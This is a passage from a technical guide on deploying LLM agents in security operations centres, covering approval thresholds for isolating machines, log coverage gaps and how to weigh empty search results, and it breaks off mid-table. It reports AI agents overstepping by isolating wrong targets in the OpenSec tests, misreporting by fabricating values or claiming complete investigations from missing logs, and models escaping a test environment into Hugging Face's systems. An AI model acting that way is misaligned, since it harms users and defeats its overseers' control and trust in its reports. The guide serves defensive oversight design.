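The right-hand side is the approval threshold. Above it, waiting for approval does more harm than good on average. The calculation excludes the disruption from isolating a machine that really is compromised, because the analyst would have isolated it anyway.

Thresholds can differ widely between, for example, an employee's laptop and a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network. Most staff cannot work without the domain controller.

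| | Laptop | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of needless disruption, *C* | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Loss from waiting, *L* | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Threshold, *C* / (*C* + *L*) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Expected cost of waiting if *p* = 0.3 | $13,500 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost of acting if *p* = 0.3 | $3,500 | $280,000 |

With the same 30% chance of an attack, the SOC should isolate the laptop at once and ask a person about the domain controller.

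*L* covers only the damage between now and a person's decision, so using the cost of an entire breach would make the threshold far too low. *L* also changes with the time of day. In the Illinois attack, nearly three and a half hours passed overnight between the first alert and the analyst's decision to cut the server off. A domain controller can be particularly expensive to leave alone, because attackers can use it to reach the rest of the network. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) includes a case study of an attacker who tried to encrypt machines across a manufacturer's network this way. If nobody could respond before morning and *L* rose to $1.6 million, the domain controller's threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.20. Paying for an analyst on call may then be better than letting an agent isolate the server.

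The SOC can also look for a less disruptive action. Microsoft offers "granular containment" for domain controllers and similar servers, which restricts an attacker while the server keeps working. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, it blocks particular ports and directions of traffic. Suppose a partial block costs $25,000 if it is needless and prevents $75,000 of the $100,000 loss. Its threshold is 25,000 / (25,000 + 75,000), or 0.25, so it may be justified at a much lower probability of attack than full isolation.

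If an agent isolates laptops at exactly *p* = 0.10, nine out of ten isolations will be needless. The formula treats each decision separately, but isolating fifty laptops in one morning would overwhelm the help desk and do more than fifty times the harm of isolating one. Even a threshold this low requires strong evidence. When only one alert in 13,000 comes from a successful attack, as in Illinois, the evidence must multiply the initial odds by about 1,400 to bring the probability to 0.10.

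### When the probability is wrong

The rule fails if *p* is just the confidence that a language model writes in its report. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 for each of several domain controllers, but only 60% of the controllers it rates that highly are under attack. Because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.80, the SOC would act, expecting an average cost of $40,000 compared with $90,000 for waiting. The true averages are $160,000 for acting and $60,000 for waiting, so following the rule would cost the SOC an average of $100,000 more per decision than waiting.

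The same error would do no harm with the laptop, since 0.6 is still well above the threshold of 0.10. The harmful error there is rating alerts at 0.3 when the real proportion of attacks is 0.05. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency, therefore matters most near the threshold. Until a SOC has measured the agent's calibration on its own alerts, it can estimate *p* by counting how often the same combination of findings turned out to be an attack in past cases. A person should decide when the combination is too rare to provide enough cases.

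The probability must also be that the proposed action is correct, because an agent may be right that an attack is under way and still isolate the wrong machine. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this with a simulated attack that began with a phishing email and progressed through stolen credentials to data theft. The agent had up to 15 steps in which it could read logs, emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains and reset users. Four models each went through 40 episodes. The first two columns below show counts calculated from the reported percentages, and the third shows the proportion of episodes with containment that included a mistake.

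| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, where the model acted | Actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |

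All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against harmless targets, taking a little over four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones. Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it investigated for longer and made a mistake in only 45% of all episodes, but most of that advantage comes from acting less often. When Sonnet contained something, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to include a wrong target, and in 15 episodes it contained nothing during a real attack.

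The experiment probably overstates how readily a well-designed SOC agent would act. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, each episode contained a real attack, and there was no human group for comparison. The models are also about a year old. Still, three of the models checked the target in a trusted source before fewer than half of their actions. A program can enforce that check for any model, for example by blocking a request to isolate a machine unless the request cites a record about that machine.

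### A wrongful lockout without a language model

Conventional automation has also made this kind of mistake. On the weekend of 19–20 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found legitimate users locked out of Microsoft Entra ID, the service that manages logins for Microsoft's business products. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that a newly launched tool for detecting leaked passwords had marked these users as high risk. According to Microsoft's explanation, relayed by the security company SOCRadar, Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' short-lived login tokens, and invalidating those tokens triggered false alerts and then lockouts for a small percentage of users.

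Many of the affected accounts had passwords that their owners used nowhere else, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, so a leak from another site was unlikely. The automatic response did not take this into account. One faulty signal affected many accounts in many organisations at once, so a SOC can't treat wrong actions as independent accidents. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes being among those blocked. A SOC therefore needs at least one emergency administrator account that its automation cannot disable, or it may be unable to reverse such a mistake.

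### The argument for speed

The case for autonomous containment comes largely from companies that sell it. Aubley argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that it lets defenders find and remove threats at machine speed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that enterprises will soon run thousands of agents, and that requiring approval for every action would create a long queue and encourage people to approve without checking.

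Microsoft has published the most detailed example. At QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file that ran code through a legitimate Windows tool. Microsoft's software raised a high-severity alert at 09:23:20, decided to isolate the computer at 09:25:02 and finished at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alert. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. Few SOCs could have a person read the alert, understand it and approve the isolation in that time. Nobody can know whether a ten-minute delay would have mattered, because that depends on what the attacker would have done.

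Microsoft says the software acts only on verdicts that meet a standard of 99% precision, or at most one wrong isolation in a hundred. That is far stricter than the laptop threshold of 0.10. A strict standard makes sense for a vendor when a single mistake could affect thousands of customers, but it must also leave some real attacks to analysts, and the precision figure doesn't show how many. The isolation expires automatically and covers only workstations, not servers or domain controllers. Even this prominent example of autonomous defence therefore works at the "act and notify" level, on the kind of machine where a mistake does the least harm.

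Microsoft's system is also weak evidence for giving an LLM agent the same power, because it correlates signals from established detectors. Microsoft first tests those detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done, before releasing them widely. An LLM agent that chooses its own targets is closer to the agents in OpenSec and would need its own precision figure.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* promises containment at machine speed but also advises human approval for high-impact actions. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos, interviewed for PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, accepts automated responses under supervision but wants a person to be able to interrupt any that could affect essential systems. They would probably agree on whether quarantining an email or isolating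 a domain controller needs approval. Actions on important accounts, or on ordinary servers at night, are harder to decide because both waiting and acting can do harm. For these, a SOC has to estimate the harm from each and its own response times.

### Limits built into the tools

Whatever level of authority a SOC chooses, the program that carries out actions has to enforce it. This first requires separate identities for reading and writing. *Careful adoption* suggests distinct "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, so that someone who manipulates the investigating agent doesn't automatically gain the power to act. Each identity should have only the privileges it needs. A program that isolates laptops doesn't need the right to delete files or change its own permissions, and its credentials for a high-impact action should be issued for that action and expire when it is complete. The NCSC's interim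 advice similarly calls for a unique identity for each agent and short-lived credentials, which a proxy can add to a request without showing them to the agent.

The program also needs a list of protected assets, such as domain controllers, emergency accounts and the systems that run machinery. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment but recommends against it, because exclusions weaken protection against serious attacks. This concern is reasonable, since attackers seek out these systems. A SOC can largely address it by moving protected assets to "prepare for approval" and calling the on-duty analyst immediately, instead of ruling out containment.

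A rate cap limits how much damage one faulty signal can do. For example, the program might isolate no more than five laptops an hour across all agents and send any further requests to a person. A cap like this could have limited a mistake such as the Entra lockouts within each organisation. But real ransomware can also hit many machines in minutes, so reaching the cap should trigger an urgent call to an analyst who can raise it, rather than just add requests to a queue.

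Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts, which reduces *C*. But the attacker regains access if nobody has looked at the case when the time runs out, so the program should warn an analyst well before then. For rollback, it has to record the previous state of whatever it changes, including any earlier restrictions, so that undoing a block doesn't remove one that a person had set for another reason. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a central page where staff can see automatic and manual actions, release devices and re-enable accounts. Some requests, such as the deletion of logs and audit records named in *Careful adoption*, should never run without human approval, however confident the agent is.

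The last control is an emergency stop. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean ending the agent's process and also cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The stop has to be outside the agent's reach. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models exploited an unknown software flaw, left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, so a SOC's agent would not normally behave this way, but the test does show that a capable agent may find a way around a control its designers thought was secure. The SOC must also decide beforehand what happens to actions already in force. Usually they should stay until a person has checked them, since reversing them all could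 release a real attacker.

### What an approval request should show

An analyst can make a useful decision only if the request contains the reasons for the action and its likely consequences. A request at two in the morning might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate the finance file server for two hours |
| Evidence for | An unknown program began renaming files at 01:52. Links to three records. |
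| Evidence against | The backup software also renames files, but no backup was due. |
| Not checked | Logins to the server, because the query failed |
| People affected | One overnight payment run, and about 60 finance staff if an analyst extends the isolation past 07:00 |
| If nobody acts | The program is renaming about 400 files a minute |
| How to undo it | Reconnect the server from the console, then restart the payment run |

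The program should fill in the target, the people affected and the steps for undoing the action from its own inventory, because the agent could get them wrong. Approval should apply only to the action shown and lapse after a few minutes. *Careful adoption* warns that an attacker can exploit a permission that a system checks only once. If the evidence or the target changes, the analyst needs a new request. If no one answers, the program should contact a second person. The SOC should decide in advance whether the program may then take a smaller, temporary step, such as blocking the suspicious program's outside connections.

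A SOC can start by requiring human approval for nearly every action, then widen the agent's authority one type of action at a time, once analysts have agreed with enough of its requests and checked how those cases turned out. Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for these reviews. The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents during office hours at first and extending them to nights and weekends later. This is sensible, but it delays autonomous containment during the hours when it helps most, because no analyst is awake to approve it.

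## Checking which logs exist before drawing conclusions

The approval request for the finance server listed a login search that had failed. A gap is harder to notice when nobody collected the log or the SIEM has already deleted it, because a search can then run correctly and still find nothing. Before the investigation starts, a SOC therefore needs to determine which hosts, event types and times its available logs cover, and give this information to the agent.

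### How evidence goes missing

Some events never produce a record because nobody switched on the log, installed the sensor or connected the machine to the SIEM. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and its foreign partners, gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers (domain controllers), so its SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two. Faulty software can also leave events unrecorded. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft had fixed the logging by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four affected event types were again not being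 logged consistently.

Other logs are incomplete by design. On a busy network link, a device may sample the traffic and record only one connection in ten, so a single connection to an attacker's server will probably be missing from the log. A SIEM also deletes records at the end of a retention period, and *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (ASD's ACSC, 2024) points out that many systems overwrite their oldest logs when storage runs out. A delayed record still exists, but it reaches the SIEM after the agent has searched.

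Records can also disappear on the way to the SIEM. On 24 January 2026, a background task at the security company WatchGuard stopped delivering some Microsoft 365 telemetry to the service that monitors customers' systems. WatchGuard's incident notice, *2026-01-24* (2026), lists the repair time as 23:30 on 26 January, more than two days later. Attackers sometimes delete logs to hide what they did. A copy survives in the SIEM if the machine sent it before the attacker deleted the original.

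Finally, a record may lack the field that connects it to other records. *SherAgent* describes a browser that sends every request through a single domain, so the logs don't show which site the user visited. Inconsistent field names cause a similar problem. A search for "src_ip" misses every record from a source where the same field is called "sourceAddress".

### Broken chains

An investigator often works backwards from an alert, finding the program that made a suspicious connection, then the program that started it, then the origin of its file. Each step relies on a record that links two things. At the SOC in *SherAgent*, 11.4% of cases had missing logs. The paper sorts the gaps into three classes:

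| What is missing | Example | How the agent got around it |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship between two things | Python contacted a malicious address, but no record showed it running the script responsible. | It found the script's name in a command line, saw that the script was a renamed text file, and searched for the original. |
| An entity, such as a file or program | A command line showed a tool unpacking an archive called KMS8_V3.1.zip, but the archive had no records of its own. | It searched for related files on the same drive. |
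| An attribute of a known entity | A file came from a USB drive, but the drive type was missing, possibly because the user had ejected the drive. | It searched for other records with the same drive letter. |

The researchers tested their agent on 125 cases with missing logs. Across three runs, it found how the attacker got in for 110 to 113 of them, compared with 65 to 74 for the SOC's earlier, loosely guided LLM system. It recovered from 93.9% of missing relationships, 88.9% of missing attributes and 78.3% of missing entities. Missing entities may be the hardest because the agent sometimes doesn't have a name to search for.

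These repairs are inferences, and the agent labels each one a "potential correlation" in its record of the investigation. In one case, the logs did not show which of several browser processes was responsible for a malicious connection. The agent chose the process closest in time to the connection, which was the wrong one.

Some gaps cannot be repaired. The researchers also selected 25 cases in which nobody could have traced the attack but the earlier system had reported success. In each of three runs, the earlier system reported success in 17 to 22 of these cases and the new one in two or three. The selection was unfair to the earlier system, but the results show that an agent can produce a convincing account from logs that cannot support one. Expired logs caused 61.8% of the new agent's incorrect results, and irrelevant records caused 33.8%.

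### Noticing that a log has gone quiet

A heartbeat is a short message that a log collector sends at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. If a collector normally reports every minute and has sent nothing for ten minutes, something is wrong with the collector, its machine or the connection. Heartbeats are particularly useful for quiet sources, such as a server with three logins a day. But a collector may keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped reading one of its logs.

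The event rate is a better test of whether records are arriving. Suppose a server produces an average of λ login records a minute, each independent of the others. The probability of seeing none for *t* minutes is then

P(no records) = e^(−λ*t*)

If a server averages four login records a minute, the probability of a 24-minute silence is e^(−96), which is practically zero. If it averages one an hour, the probability is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the SOC can infer almost nothing from the silence and has to rely on the heartbeat.

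Partial log losses are harder to detect than total ones. If a source averages 400 independent records an hour, the count will typically vary by about √400, or 20. A count of 300 is suspicious, but one of 385 isn't, and a fault that drops one record in twenty will usually go unnoticed. Real logs vary more than this because staff go home at night and attacks come in bursts. A SOC should compare each count with the same hour in previous weeks and set the threshold from that history.

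In September 2024, Microsoft failed to collect some of its customers' security logs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* quotes the company's preliminary review, which puts the start of the problem at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. A fix for Microsoft's log collection service had triggered a bug in an internal monitoring agent, and some of these agents then failed to upload log data properly. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a workaround. It periodically restarted the agents or servers, which was only partly effective. The customer notice seen by Business Insider dates the malfunction from 2 to 19 September. A Microsoft vice-president later told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had resolved the issue by rolling back a service change.

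The affected data included Entra sign-in logs and security alerts in Sentinel. Some of the records are permanently lost. Only part of the data was missing, so a customer who just checked whether Entra records were still arriving could easily have missed the loss. Comparing sign-in counts with normal levels would have been more likely to reveal it, depending on how much data that customer had lost.

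The incident also affects later investigations, because an agent that looks back at early September 2024 will find a log with plausible start and end dates and an unmarked gap in the middle. SOCs therefore need to keep a list of known gaps for at least as long as they keep the logs.

Heartbeats and event rates would not reliably reveal a fault like the one in Copilot Studio, since administrative actions may be too rare to have a useful normal rate. To test whether these actions are logged, the SOC can regularly perform a harmless one, such as changing a setting on a test account, and check that the matching record arrives and how long it takes.

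### A coverage table for one alert

Ordinary software should build the coverage table from the SIEM and the organisation's inventory of machines. If the model built it from its own searches, it could mistake a missing log for one that recorded no activity. The inventory is essential because the SIEM has no record of a machine that never sent it data.

As an example, suppose the password-guessing alert from the scope above fires for the server web-07 at 14:20 UTC on 12 November. The customer has 40 servers, and the agent starts work at 14:55. The software might provide this table (all the figures are invented):

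| Source | Hosts covered | First and last event | Expected rate | Latest rate | Usual delay | Retention | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login log, web-07 | web-07 | 14 August to 14:31 today | 240 an hour | 1,900 an hour until 14:31, then none | Under 1 minute | 90 days | None |
| Login logs, other servers | 36 of 39 | 14 August to 14:55 today | 5,000 an hour | 4,900 an hour | Under 1 minute | 90 days | None |
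| Process events | 31 of 40, not web-07 | 13 October to 14:55 today | 80,000 an hour | 82,000 an hour | 2 minutes | 30 days | None |
| Firewall connections | All 40 | 5 November to 14:40 today | 60,000 an hour | 61,000 an hour | 15 minutes | 7 days | 1 in 10 |

The agent, or a program, can then compare each question in the investigation with the table:

| Question | Can these logs answer it? |
|---|---|
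| Did a targeted account log in to web-07 between 13:50 and 14:50? | Only up to 14:31. The last 19 minutes are missing. |
| Did the same address guess passwords on other servers? | For 36 of them. The other three send no login records. |
| Which programs did an intruder run on web-07? | No. A list of current processes would show only those still running. |
| Did web-07 connect to an outside address after the alert? | A record would prove it, but with one connection in ten recorded, a missing record means little. Records from after 14:40 may still be on their way. |
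| Had the guessing address contacted web-07 before? | The login log covers login attempts since 14 August. Other connections go back only to 5 November. |

The 24-minute gap in web-07's login records is the most urgent finding. The server normally produces four login records a minute and was producing far more during the attack, so the gap can't be chance. The collector may have crashed under the load, or an intruder may have got in and switched it off. The scope requires the agent to hand over a case when login records do not cover the whole window, so the agent should escalate this one even if every recorded login attempt failed.

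Sampling also limits what the agent can conclude. If web-07 had made three connections to an attacker's server, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that the firewall log recorded none of them. Even when a source has complete coverage, the agent needs a rule for interpreting an empty result.

The agent can sometimes fill a gap in the logs from another source. The firewall records for the missing 19 minutes should have arrived by 15:05. A long SSH connection from the address that was guessing passwords would suggest that a login had succeeded, since failed attempts usually end within seconds.

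### Available, retrieved and cited

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle changes in the available logs. The researchers reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports on advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who try to remain in a network for a long time). They generated 16.4 million log records of attack and normal activity, of which less than 0.07% belonged to the attacks. They then presented the attacks with seven different selections of logs, which produced 370 cases because not every selection suited every attack.

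To limit costs, the main experiments used ten of the 56 attacks. The last column shows how many steps in those ten attacks an investigator could have established from the logs provided.

| Condition | Logs available to the agent | Attack steps with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Logs from individual machines | 85.3% |
| Network-only | Logs from network devices | 37.3% |
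| Tiered retention | 8 hours of endpoint logs, 6 of network and application logs, 4 of perimeter logs | 65.3% |
| Group sampling | About half of the groups of related network and perimeter events, with endpoint logs intact | 94.7% |
| Targeted suppression | Everything except the records needed to establish one chosen step | 85.3% |
| Matched removal | Everything except the same number of harmless records | 97.3% |

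Endpoint logs were far more informative than network logs in these attacks. The researchers shortened the retention windows to match attacks that mostly lasted a few hours, so the retention figure is not a forecast for real SOCs, which keep logs for weeks or months.

In each case, the agent received three unverified leads, only one of which came from the attack. It also had read-only search tools and a list of the available log sources. It had to write a report and cite the identifiers of the supporting records for every step it claimed.

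An attack step counts as supported only if the records together establish it. In one attack, for example, a web server program created a file called error2.aspx. The record of the file's creation identifies the program only by a number, so establishing the step also takes a second record that links the number to the program's name. Of the steps that the full logs could support, 70.1% needed at least two records. When more than one combination of records could establish a step, the researchers accepted any of them.

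Wang and colleagues applied this test at three points. *N* is the number of attack steps, *R* the number for which the available logs contain enough evidence, *O* the number for which the agent's searches returned enough, and *K* the number for which the report cited enough. The proportion of the attack that the report supports is then

*K*/*N* = (*R*/*N*) × (*O*/*R*) × (*K*/*O*)

The figures below are for GPT-6-Astra, the best of the eleven models. They include a step once for each set of logs in which the agent might have found it.

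| Stage | Steps | Share of the previous stage | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the attacks (*N*) | 340 | | |
| Available (*R*) | 278 | 81.8% | 62 |
| Retrieved (*O*) | 210 | 75.5% | 68 |
| Cited (*K*) | 134 | 63.8% | 76 |

Multiplying the three proportions gives 0.818 × 0.755 × 0.638 = 0.394, so the reports supported 39.4% of the attack steps. Only better logging could have helped with 62 of the unsupported steps. Another 68 required better searches, and the remaining 76 required more complete citations. The "retrieved" figure may overstate what the model saw, because it counts a record even if the search tool showed the model only a shortened preview.

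Across the eleven models, the agents retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the recoverable steps and cited enough for 25.0%. Without four older MiniMax models, these averages rise to about 57% and 36%. Even GPT-6-Astra cited enough evidence for only 48.2% of the steps it could have established, so missing logs explain less than half of what its reports left out.

### When the logs change

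Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent without network logs misses only the steps that those logs recorded. They compared reports written with full logs to reports written with endpoint logs alone, counting only steps that an investigator could establish in both conditions. Eleven models and 41 such steps gave 451 pairs.

With full logs, the reports supported 124 of the 451 steps (27.5%). With endpoint logs, they supported 117 (25.9%), a fall of only 1.6 percentage points, but these were often different steps. The reports still supported 80 of the original 124 but no longer supported the other 44 (35.5%), and they supported 37 new ones. For 32 of the 44 lost steps, the agent never retrieved enough evidence. For the other 12, it retrieved the evidence but did not cite it.

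The separate results for each model make this average look less alarming for strong models:

| Model | Supported with full logs | Still supported | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 19 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
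| Four older MiniMax models | 11 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| All eleven | 124 | 80 | 44 | 37 |

The first three models lost only 5 of 55 steps between them. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 19 of 33. GPT-5.6-Luna did much better overall with fewer logs but still lost half of what it had previously supported.

The missing network logs probably didn't cause all of the losses. The comparison uses one run per condition, and a model may investigate differently each time, even with identical logs. The matched-removal condition gives a rough estimate of this variation. It removes only harmless records, but the reports still lost 21 of the 81 steps they had supported with full logs, or 26%. That comparison used a somewhat different set of attacks, so subtracting 26% from 35.5% would not give the exact effect of the missing network logs. Still, the result suggests that much of the instability would appear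 without any serious gap in the logs. To measure the effect of losing a source, a SOC should run its agent several times with the source and several times without it.

### Searching a log that was not there

In a reconstruction of a 2019 intrusion by the group APT27, involving the file error2.aspx, an agent running MiniMax-M3 in a simple ReAct loop failed to adapt to missing logs. With full logs, one of its searches on the affected machine returned both records needed to show that the web server program had created the file. Both records were still available when the agent had only endpoint logs, but it queried a web-access log that did not exist in that condition and never retrieved them.

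Wang and colleagues had given the agent a list of its log sources, so a coverage table in the prompt may not be enough. If the agent queries a missing source, the search tool should return an explicit error and list the sources that exist. The agent could then look for the same fact in those sources. The problem affected more than one case. The agent supported 31 steps with full logs but only 8 of those steps with endpoint logs, even though an investigator could have established all 31 with either set of logs.

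GPT-5.6-Sol handled a similar gap much better when it reconstructed an attack with the Spyder malware. It had only network logs, and its searches for two of the three leads found no records. It followed the third to an outside server and documented the traffic between the two machines. Its report did not invent a sequence of programs on the affected machine, and it listed possible data theft as a hypothesis. Network logs could establish only seven of the attack's ten steps. For example, they can show that a machine downloaded a file, but not that anyone opened it. The report supported six of those seven steps, which is 60% of the whole attack.

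APTInvestBench is also a limited guide to real investigations because its logs are synthetic and its main results come from only ten attacks. Its score measures whether a report cites enough records to establish a step, so a report can earn credit for a step it describes wrongly. Synthetic logs are still useful because a real SOC rarely knows every step of an attack. They are one of the few ways to tell whether an agent overlooked evidence or the logs never contained it.

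### Deciding which gaps to close

Few organisations can collect every log. In its 2024 guide, ASD's ACSC ranks 16 log sources for office networks, mainly by how likely attackers are to target a system and how much damage they could do there. Critical systems come first, followed by internet-facing services and the servers that manage identities. User computers are tenth. In its 2025 guide, ASD's ACSC accepts that organisations may decide after a risk assessment to collect logs from only some of their desktops. The agent then needs a list of the covered machines, because it can't tell from a figure such as "60% of desktops" whether the desktop in the alert is covered.

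Many of the incorrect results in *SherAgent* came from expired logs, so retention deserves particular attention. According to the 2024 guide, default retention periods are often too short. Some malware stays in a network for 70 to 200 days before it causes obvious harm, and organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Keeping older logs in slower storage reduces the cost of long retention. The coverage table should list these archives separately, so that an agent without access to them can still tell the analyst that they exist.

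ASD's ACSC also recommends fields that help investigators connect records. These include a device identifier, the source and destination addresses, the user and a unique event identifier, which lets an agent cite the exact record. Timestamps should be accurate, ideally to the millisecond, and use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If a server's clock is an hour wrong, a login during the attack can fall outside the agent's search window. The guide also suggests recording the commands that users or programs ran, where appropriate. These can be especially useful to an agent because they often contain the file names it needs to reconnect a broken chain of events.

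## Empty results and the rule for closing an alert

A log can cover the right host and the right hours and still contain nothing that matches an agent's search. Since nearly all alerts are harmless, an agent that closes every alert after an empty search will usually be right, but it will also close alerts about real attacks when it has searched in the wrong place. A SOC therefore has to decide how much weight to give an empty result and what else the agent must establish before closing an alert.

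### Records, no records and failed queries

Suppose an agent searches for successful logins from a suspicious address. The query may return records, run correctly and find none, or fail, for example because the SIEM times out. An empty result is evidence, though sometimes weak, that no such logins occurred. A failed query provides no evidence, so the agent should repeat it or report that part of the investigation as unfinished. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sets a similar standard. If a necessary tool keeps failing, the agent must report that it can't produce a reliable result or mark the parts it couldn't verify. An agent that works around the failure and presents its answer as complete does not pass.

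Models handle missing data much better when the tool reports that it failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from a tool, and had every tool return something unusable. When the tool reported a timeout or a server error, the model never asserted a value or gave a false reason for not answering. It did one or the other in 45% of cases when the tool reported success but returned a redacted value, and in 8% of cases after an empty result. An instruction to start each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The model is older and the tools were simulated, but the line is easy to add and a program can read it.

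Some queries fail without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services that agents use as tools. On one service, a search for people with the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while the same search with "vice_president" returned none because the service didn't support that value. When the company-size filter was in the wrong format, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 results, the same number as without the filter. In 94 agent runs that ended on an empty result, the agent tried another value in 11 and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs, it wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find. Listing the permitted values in the tool's definition cut failures on one such filter from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services,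 but the results are unfavorable to the services on it.

A SIEM search can go wrong in the same way if the agent uses the wrong field name or spells an account differently from the log. A control query catches many of these mistakes. If a search for logins by "backup-admin" on a server returns nothing, the agent can search for all logins on that server in the same period, pick an account from the results, and search for that account by name. If the control also returns nothing, the agent should treat the original query as failed.

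A result can also be incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that presents them as the full set. If those 1,000 contain no successful login, there could still be one in the other 9,000. The tool should report the total number of matches along with the records it returns.

### What an empty result is worth

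Forensic scientists have the same problem when they look for a trace and don't find it. Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, call this negative evidence and warn against dismissing it with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of…’*, use Bayes' rule to work out when it counts as evidence. In one of their examples, a woman is said to have spat on her attacker's T-shirt. Finding none of her DNA on the suspect's shirt counts in his favour, unless he changed his shirt straight after the attack, in which case the finding is neutral.

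For an alert, let *p* be the probability of an attack before the search. Let *d* be the probability that the search would return a matching record if the attack were real, and *b* the probability that it would return one if the activity were harmless. After an empty result, the probability of an attack is

P(attack | no records) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

Suppose that *p* is 10% and that harmless activity never produces such records, so *b* is zero.

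| Chance that the search would show a real attack (*d*) | Calculation | Probability of attack after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90) | 7.2% |
| 0%, because the source does not record this activity | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90) | 10% |

An empty result can therefore be strong evidence, weak evidence or no evidence, depending on *d*. In the web-07 example, the sampled firewall log has a 27% chance of showing at least one of three connections to an attacker's server, which puts it near the middle row.

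The value of *d* depends on the query as well as the log. If a log would show the attack 90% of the time, but the agent's filter has a 20% chance of using the wrong term, *d* falls to 72%. An empty result then leaves the probability of an attack at 3.0% instead of 1.1%. A SOC can estimate *d* by staging harmless versions of an attack and counting how often the agent's standard search finds them.

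Several empty results are weaker evidence against an attack if they all come from the same log. If three independent searches each have a 90% chance of showing an attack and all come back empty, they lower a 10% probability of an attack to about 0.01%. But if all three rely on a log that has a 5% chance of having lost the relevant records, the chance that they all miss a real attack is at least 5%. The probability of an attack then falls only to about 0.6%, roughly fifty times higher than with independent searches. An agent learns even less by rewording the same query several times.

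An empty result can also make an attack more likely. Suppose a server sends a large encrypted transfer out at night, and the only plausible harmless explanation is a backup. The backup software writes a job record 95% of the time, and an attacker would never produce one. Here *d* is zero and *b* is 0.95, so finding no job record raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 69%. An agent that treated the empty result as reassuring would wrongly conclude that an attack was less likely.

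The costs determine how low the probability of an attack must be before closing an alert makes sense. If an analyst's review costs $15 and a missed attack costs $30,000, closing is cheaper only when the probability is below 15/30,000, or 0.05%. This assumes that the analyst would recognise the attack. If attacks account for 0.5% of alerts of a given type, one search with a *d* of 90% that finds nothing lowers the probability to about that limit. If they account for 10%, the searches together would need to catch more than 99.5% of attacks.

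### How five common designs close alerts

Tsegai and colleagues examined how agents use empty results. Their test set, ALERT-BENCH, contains the 1,247 replayed alerts described earlier, 225 of them from an attack on a simulated company. The normal activity in the logs is also synthetic, according to the description of the *AIT Alert Data Set*. Each agent started with one alert and had to search the SIEM itself, then close or escalate the alert. All the agents used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools but followed five different strategies. The counts in the table were calculated from the reported rates and scores.

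| Strategy | How it investigates | Attack alerts closed, of 225 |
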